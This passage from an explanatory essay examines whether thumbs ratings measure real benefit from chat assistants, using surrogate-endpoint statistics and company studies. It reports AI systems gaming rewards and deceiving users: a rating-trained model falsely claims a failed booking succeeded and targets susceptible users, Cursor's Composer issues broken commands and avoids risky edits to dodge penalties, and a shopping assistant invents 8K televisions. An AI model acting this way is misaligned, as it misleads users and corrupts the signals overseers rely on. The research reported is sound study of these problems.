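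This would barely show in an average rating. Suppose 98% of users keep rating 80% of replies positively, while the positive share among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 100%. The overall share rises from 79.4% to 80.4%, which the company sees as a slight improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data.

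Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but not in every setting. In one, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error users couldn't see. Ordinary training on ratings taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

Williams and colleagues argue that a model trained on user ratings can learn to exploit an individual rater's weaknesses, a risk that is mostly absent with annotators' ratings. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. But a user reveals a good deal about herself in the conversation before she rates the reply.

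The experiment is now two years old, and its simulated users made the problem easier to learn than it would be in a real product because they routinely rated the model's replies. If real users rated 0.1% of replies and 2% of those users were susceptible, a million replies would yield only about 20 ratings from susceptible users. A billion replies would yield about 20,000, so a very large service could collect enough for a pattern to emerge, but the pattern would be mixed in with ratings that people gave for many other reasons.

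Simulated users also differ from people in ways that can change results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling a simulated user to say "please", "thank you" and "sorry" less often moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but did worse on a separate benchmark. Some of what a model learns from simulated users may therefore work only on them.

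No one appears to have published a replication of the targeting result with real users. Williams and colleagues say that running one would be costly and could be unethical, since it would mean letting a model learn to harm people. They did find harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models of several sizes after similar training. They also point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made a model better at convincing real evaluators that its wrong answers were right. That study supports the broader claim that models can learn to exploit the people who rate them, but not the claim that they single out a vulnerable few.

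*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small number of malicious ratings can spread false information to all of a model's users.

### How developers use ratings now

Recent documents from the major developers describe several uses of ratings that give users less direct control over what the model learns. Anthropic uses thumbs ratings to find difficult conversations. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic invented relationship scenarios in which the user pushes back or tells only one side of the story. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

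Anthropic then tested the new models using conversations that users had shared by clicking the thumbs buttons. Researchers picked conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue from the middle, as if it had written the earlier sycophantic replies itself. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that many things change between models, so it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data.

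A test like this depends on the conversation, not the user's rating. A thumbs-up on a flattering reply would mislead a reward model, but that conversation is as useful for testing as one with a thumbs-down. The remaining weakness is that the test cases come only from people who clicked a rating.

For its social characters, Meta relied mainly on annotators' judgments, while xAI used AI models as judges to train Grok 4.1's style and personality. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the company then spent two weeks comparing early builds with the previous model on live traffic, and that users preferred the new model in 64.78% of blind pairwise comparisons. A warmer or fuller style could account for some of that preference. In xAI's example, a user writes about missing a cat, and the new model's reply is longer than the old model's and ends with a heart.

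OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router in ChatGPT that sent each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. OpenAI continuously trained the router on how often users preferred the responses, when they switched models, and measured correctness. A bias in users' preferences could therefore make the router send a question to the wrong model, but it wouldn't directly teach either model to flatter. For a model it launched in August 2026, OpenAI reported results on benchmarks of challenging prompts and said it continues to monitor the same categories after launch.

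The coding company Cursor lets users' behaviour influence its model much more directly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Neither measure is a thumbs rating, and keeping an edit is probably better evidence of helpfulness than a thumbs rating, since programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

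Composer learned to exploit even these rewards by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model was never penalised for them. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. The same thing could happen with thumbs ratings if a company trained only on rated replies. A model could improve its score by making dissatisfied users less likely to click, for example by ending the conversation before they found the mistake.

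Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that users with work to do expose such tricks faster than a simulation would. That is plausible for code, which users can run, but less so for personal advice.

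Most of Composer's feedback currently arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but more informative as Composer's tasks get longer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

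## How to test whether ratings can stand in for benefit

Cursor can find out within an hour whether a programmer kept an edit. A company may have to wait months to learn whether its assistant left people better off, but it has to choose between versions long before then. It therefore needs a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome.

Medical researchers often rely on surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives, which researchers expect to predict benefit or harm. For example, a cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

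Surrogates can mislead badly. Patients with certain irregular heart rhythms are more likely to die of heart disease, so researchers assumed that suppressing those rhythms with a drug would save lives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that suppressed the rhythms and won approval before follow-up trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

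### Why a correlation is not enough

To choose between versions of an assistant, a company needs to know whether a change that raises ratings also raises the share of problems solved. Even if it finds that well-rated replies usually solve the user's problem, it may still launch the wrong version.

In this simplified, invented example, users rate every reply from two assistants. Assistant A solves 70% of problems. Its users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the replies that solve their problem and 20% of those that don't. Assistant B solves 60% of problems but is more agreeable, and its users give a thumbs-up to 75% of the replies that solve their problem and 45% of those that don't.

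| Per 100 replies | Assistant A | Assistant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved | 70 | 60 |
| Thumbs-ups on solved problems | 42 | 45 |
| Thumbs-ups on unsolved problems | 6 | 18 |
| All thumbs-ups | 48 | 63 |
| Share solved among thumbs-ups | 88% | 71% |
| Share solved among thumbs-downs | 54% | 41% |

A thumbs-up predicts success for each assistant. It also predicts success when the company pools all 200 replies, where 78% of those with a thumbs-up solved the problem, compared with 48% of those with a thumbs-down. Yet B is rated 15 points higher and solves fewer problems.

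Let $s$ be the share of problems solved, $h$ the thumbs-up rate on solved problems and $m$ the rate on unsolved ones. Then

$$\text{positive share} = s\,h + (1-s)\,m.$$

If both assistants had the same $h$ and $m$, with $h$ above $m$, the one that solved more problems would always get more thumbs-ups. With A's $h$ and $m$, B would score 44%, four points below A. The other 19 points of B's score come from its effect on how people rate a given result.

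Collecting more ratings would only make the wrong answer more precise. Correcting for who clicks would not help because everyone clicks, and adding a frozen reference model would not help because users' standards haven't drifted. Controlling for style might help, but only if B's advantage came from length or formatting.

In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Under the Prentice criterion, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. The main requirement, as Weir and Taylor explain it, is that the surrogate captures everything about the outcome that depends on the treatment. For the assistants, this means

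$$P(\text{solved} \mid \text{rating, assistant}) = P(\text{solved} \mid \text{rating}).$$

Once you know how the user rated a reply, knowing which assistant wrote it should not help you predict whether the reply solved the problem. The example fails this test because a reply with a thumbs-up has an 88% chance of having solved the problem if A wrote it, but a 71% chance if B did. If the two assistants passed, and thumbs-ups still predicted success, the assistant with more thumbs-ups would have to be the one that solved more problems.

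In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) called failures like the heart drug's the "surrogate paradox". A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even when the surrogate itself improves the outcome, and even with surrogates that meet several formal definitions.

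In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, VanderWeele (2013) examined when the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele suggested asking about a possible surrogate. The right-hand column gives examples for chat assistants.

| Question | How it might go wrong with thumbs ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Could the change harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? | A new version is warmer, which earns thumbs-ups, but asks fewer questions and so gives worse advice |
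| Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? | Enthusiastic users rate generously and also work harder at following advice |
| Could the change affect the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate matters to the outcome only in others? | A new version pleases people who chat for company, but satisfaction improves results only for people with practical problems |

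In the last and least obvious case, suppose half of the users want company and half want practical help, and that satisfied practical users are more likely to follow good advice. A new version raises the share of satisfied users by 20 percentage points among those who want company and lowers it by 5 points among those who want practical help. Average satisfaction rises by 7.5 points, but fewer people follow good advice and nobody else benefits.

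If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", a researcher can be more confident in the surrogate. That answer is hard to give for thumbs ratings. Clicking the button does nothing for the user, so any benefit to her must come from something else.

### What Meta's 0.95 correlation means

Han and colleagues report a 0.95 correlation between predicted and actual hearts across ten versions of Meta's model. The correlation does compare changes to a product, but it doesn't measure whether users were better off.

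An equally accurate predictor of thumbs-ups would correctly forecast that assistant B would get more of them than assistant A. The company would then launch assistant B, even though it solves fewer problems.

To test whether hearts can stand in for benefit, Meta would have to replace the actual hearts in this comparison with a measure of what happened to users later. Ten versions would allow only a rough test, because a correlation across ten points has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

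The link that Meta found between first-day hearts and return visits can't fill this gap, because it compares users rather than versions.

### Testing many changes

A better study would test many changes to an assistant, each in its own randomised experiment, and record both ratings and later outcomes. One change might shorten the replies, another might make the assistant question doubtful claims, and another might come from training on ratings. The researchers would calculate each change's effects on ratings and on outcomes, then plot the two against each other. If changes that raised ratings also reliably improved outcomes, ratings would be a useful surrogate for those outcomes when testing similar changes.

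Medical statisticians test whether a surrogate can stand in for an outcome by combining many trials. Weir and Taylor describe two measures of a surrogate's strength, one for individual patients and one for whole trials. Ratings of the assistants in the example would do well on the first measure, because a thumbs-up predicts success for an individual reply, and badly on the second. Statisticians also calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify expecting any improvement in the outcome. A chat company could use the same method to learn, for example, that users usually benefit when the positive share rises by five points, but that a one-point rise is not evidence of benefit.

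Random error can make such a plot look better than it should. Suppose the group given the new version happens to be slightly more cheerful. Its members may give more thumbs-ups and report better lives a month later, even if the change had no effect. Across many experiments, these chance differences alone produce a correlation between ratings and reported benefit.

In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,500 A/B tests. The true effects on the early metric and the later outcome had a correlation of 0.2, while the random errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. With those settings, the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53, which overstates how closely the true effects are related. Researchers can avoid this bias by randomly splitting the users in each experiment, then measuring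 the effect on ratings in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

The plot also has to include the kinds of change that the company will later judge by ratings. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, with 15 online platforms and four universities represented. Participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class. A formula that works for changes to notifications may fail for changes to a ranking algorithm.

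A surrogate can stop predicting an outcome once people try to raise it directly. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and so starts sending every user a notification on day 7. Activity that day would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. Training a model on thumbs ratings carries the same risk, so a surrogate that has worked for ordinary bug fixes may fail for a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups.

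### How recommender companies have tested early metrics

Companies that recommend films, videos and posts have run many experiments of this sort. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data from 200 A/B tests at Netflix, with 1,098 test groups, to predict each change's effect over 63 days. These predictions would have led to the same launch decisions as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

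That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most changes at Netflix don't produce a clear improvement. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the early prediction, 79% were clear successes after 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the clear successes. Together with the 95%, these figures imply that only about one test group in ten was a success, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. None of the changes that would have been launched based on the early prediction proved clearly harmful.

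Netflix also had an easier task than a chat company would. Its early measure was the same quantity as its later outcome, and the 63-day average included the first 14 days. A chat company would use clicks to predict something different, such as whether users had solved their problems.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tested early metrics that differed from the long-term outcome, using 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define a metric's quality as the correlation between its measured short-term effect and the true long-term effect:

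$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the true effects on the metric and on the outcome, the noise is the variance of the random error in an experiment, and the signal is the variance of the metric's true effects across experiments. If $\rho$ is 0.6 and the noise is three times the signal, the quality is 0.3. Four times as many users would raise it to about 0.45, but adding users could never raise it above 0.6. Because ratings are so rare, the noise matters a good deal. A huge company can have enough users to make the noise small, but its metric may still have a low $\rho$.

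Experts had chosen three metrics they thought relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. In the table, sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric clearly moved. The agreement score rises when a metric moves in the same direction as the long-term outcome and falls when it moves in the opposite direction.

| Early metric | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
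| Metric 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Weighted combination | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Metric 3 had seemed sensible to the experts but turned out to be nearly useless. The metric that moved most often also agreed with the outcome much less than the one that rarely moved. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) likewise reports that metrics which respond more readily in the short term tend to detect fewer long-term effects. No chat company appears to have published such figures for thumbs ratings.

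Most workshop participants thought early effects rarely reverse. Sigerson and colleagues caution that there is little systematic public evidence on this. They also say reversals are more common in some areas, including changes to signals of content quality.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removed several quality signals from its ranking for some users, including those against clickbait | Higher activity on most measures after a month | Lower activity after two years |
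| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

In another experiment, Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their searches but came back less often over time. At a chat company, the same pattern might show up in the short term as longer conversations. If flattery resembles clickbait, these reversals are a closer guide to thumbs ratings than the overall record, but that is a guess.

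All of these examples still use later use of the product as the outcome, which isn't the same as benefit. The trials that followed users of sycophantic and friendly assistants measured outcomes closer to benefit, but each tested only a few versions. A convincing study would measure outcomes like theirs across as many experiments as Netflix has. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment when checking a surrogate, and that even a few such experiments can teach a company a lot.

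### Ratings given after the consequences are known

A company could instead keep the ratings but change when it asks for them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on two kinds of feedback. A simulated customer rated the conversation either as soon as it ended or after choosing a product and learning whether it met the requirement.

The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Each choice received a score for its true value to the customer:

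- A product that failed the requirement scored −1.
- Buying nothing scored 0.
- A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily during training while the true value fell below zero. The assistant had learned to exaggerate. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none of the three available had 8K resolution, it falsely said that two did. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

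In the main experiments, language models played the customers and simulated the consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation matter less than a customer's false hopes, because the assistant can influence the customer but not the simulation. That removes one incentive to deceive, though a simulator that models the world inaccurately would still reward bad advice. The researchers also ran an online study, in which people made better choices with the assistant trained on hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

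In the two-assistant example, waiting to collect ratings until users know the result would correct the ranking even if B's charm still raised its ratings somewhat. Suppose A's users then give a thumbs-up to 95% of solved problems and 10% of unsolved ones, and B's users to 97% and 20%. A would get a thumbs-up on 69.5% of problems and B on 66.2%.

A customer who opens the box finds out whether the television has the right resolution. The employee who sent the furious email would learn within days whether her manager had changed the rota, but not what a calmer email would have achieved. She might also blame good advice for a bad outcome that was due to luck. People who come to believe something false may never discover the consequences, as with the Claude users who remained convinced of what they had been told. Delayed ratings also depend on who answers the company's request for them.

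### Follow-up surveys

A company could randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant and survey some of them a month later, whether or not they had ever rated a reply. The survey wouldn't need to ask whether the assistant had helped. If people with one version were less lonely or handled their problems better, the version would be the likely cause because users were assigned at random, even though no individual could know how life would have gone with the other version.

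Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, review questionnaires that psychologists have already validated for measuring social detachment, well-being, confidence in one's own abilities and much else. Newer questionnaires measure emotional attachment to chatbots and dependence on them. The researchers argue for treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people, much as a medical trial would.

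Such questionnaires cover a person's whole life, in which an assistant may play a small part, so its effects on the answers are likely to be small. By the usual formula, a study needs about 1,570 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Testing forty product changes, each with its own comparison group, would take about 125,000 answers. A service with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many, but few universities could.

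The answers would have weaknesses too. Mitchell and colleagues note that people drop out of long studies, that those willing to take part are unusual, and that participants may behave differently when they know someone is recording their conversations. Dropout is especially harmful if it differs between versions. If people drop out because the worse version served them badly, the remaining answers will make it look better than it was.

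A company could have a model estimate people's well-being from what they type instead of surveying them. Mitchell and colleagues consider such estimates weak approximations unless they have been properly validated. An assistant could also change the estimate by changing how people write, without changing how they feel.

### Task outcomes

For some requests, a company can observe a result directly, such as whether the user copied a draft or a program ran. These results depend less on how the user felt about the reply than ratings do, but they can also rank assistants wrongly. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) attributes this to people bringing harder tasks to an assistant they trust.

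In Li's invented example, 100 users of each model first ask for a routine email, and the company counts a success if the draft is usable. Both models succeed 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are usually excellent, while the old model's are usually only adequate. Users who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, and users who get an adequate one make another routine request.

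| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request, all routine | 90% usable | 90% usable |
| Second request, routine | 80 requests, 90% usable | 10 requests, 90% usable |
| Second request, difficult | 10 requests, 30% usable | 80 requests, 70% usable |
| Second request, all | 83.3% usable | 72.2% usable |
| Average of the two rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

An A/B test can favour an old model over a new one that is as good on routine requests and far better on difficult ones. Thumbs ratings could have the same problem, since users who attempt harder tasks will meet more failures. A model could even raise its score by steering people towards easy tasks.

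Li recommends that companies report which tasks people brought as well as how often the model succeeded at each. Giving both models the same prompts would also produce a fair comparison on those prompts, but it would miss the value of a model encouraging people to try something harder. The company sees only the part of the task that happens in its product, so it may know that the employee copied the email but not what her manager did next.

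### Corrections that users write

Users often use their next message to say what went wrong. If the employee types "the policy only covers night shifts", the company learns far more than it would from a thumbs-down. Researchers disagree about how useful such messages are for improving a model.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this on replies that had drawn complaints in public chat logs. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each reply twice, once using the user's complaint and once from scratch. For one of the logs, a reward model then compared the two versions. It preferred the version based on the complaint only 48% of the time when given the complaint, and 19% when given only the original question.

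The researchers then trained two small models on these rewrites, using conversations from two sources. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, training on complaint-based rewrites gave better results than training on rewrites from scratch in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer, more complicated requests, training on complaint-based rewrites gave worse results in all four. One possible reason is that models trained to guess at unstated wishes follow clear instructions less closely.

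They also tried rewarding replies that users had praised and penalising those they had complained about, without using the content of the messages. This is closer to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results were mixed. Praise was also a questionable guide, because some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual way of judging it is flawed. They had models revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

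They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge to compare the two revisions. It chose the fixed revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small model. The judge seems to have overweighted changes of style. It also did worse on problems that a model couldn't fix without help, perhaps because spotting a mistake takes much the same knowledge as correcting it.

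In a more controlled test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues inserted errors into good replies to technical questions and varied how much they told the model.

| What the model was told | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model only that something is wrong gives it about as much information as a thumbs-down. This produced roughly a third of the improvement that a full correction did, so a thumbs-down alone may help a model repair a reply if the user was right to object.

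The results from real conversations are less certain. Another model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, and it agreed only weakly with a human checker on these examples (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better on the inserted errors, at 0.81. The judge also failed on the inserted errors, choosing the corrected reply only 54.6% of the time for the large model.

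The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, an automated judge often failed to prefer revisions that used the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain this well, and their explanation might also account for the poor WildBench results, since those came from an AI judge too. But they didn't train any models on the feedback, and a correction can fix one reply without teaching a model anything useful for the next user.

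A fair test of training would also leave out feedback that adds a personal requirement. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe is the right revision for that person but not for everyone who asks about pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such cases, which made up about half of the feedback they found. The test would then score the trained models on problems with known answers, so that the result wouldn't depend on an AI judge.

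Even then, the company would learn only about errors that users had noticed. If the employee believes the invented policy is real, she won't correct it.
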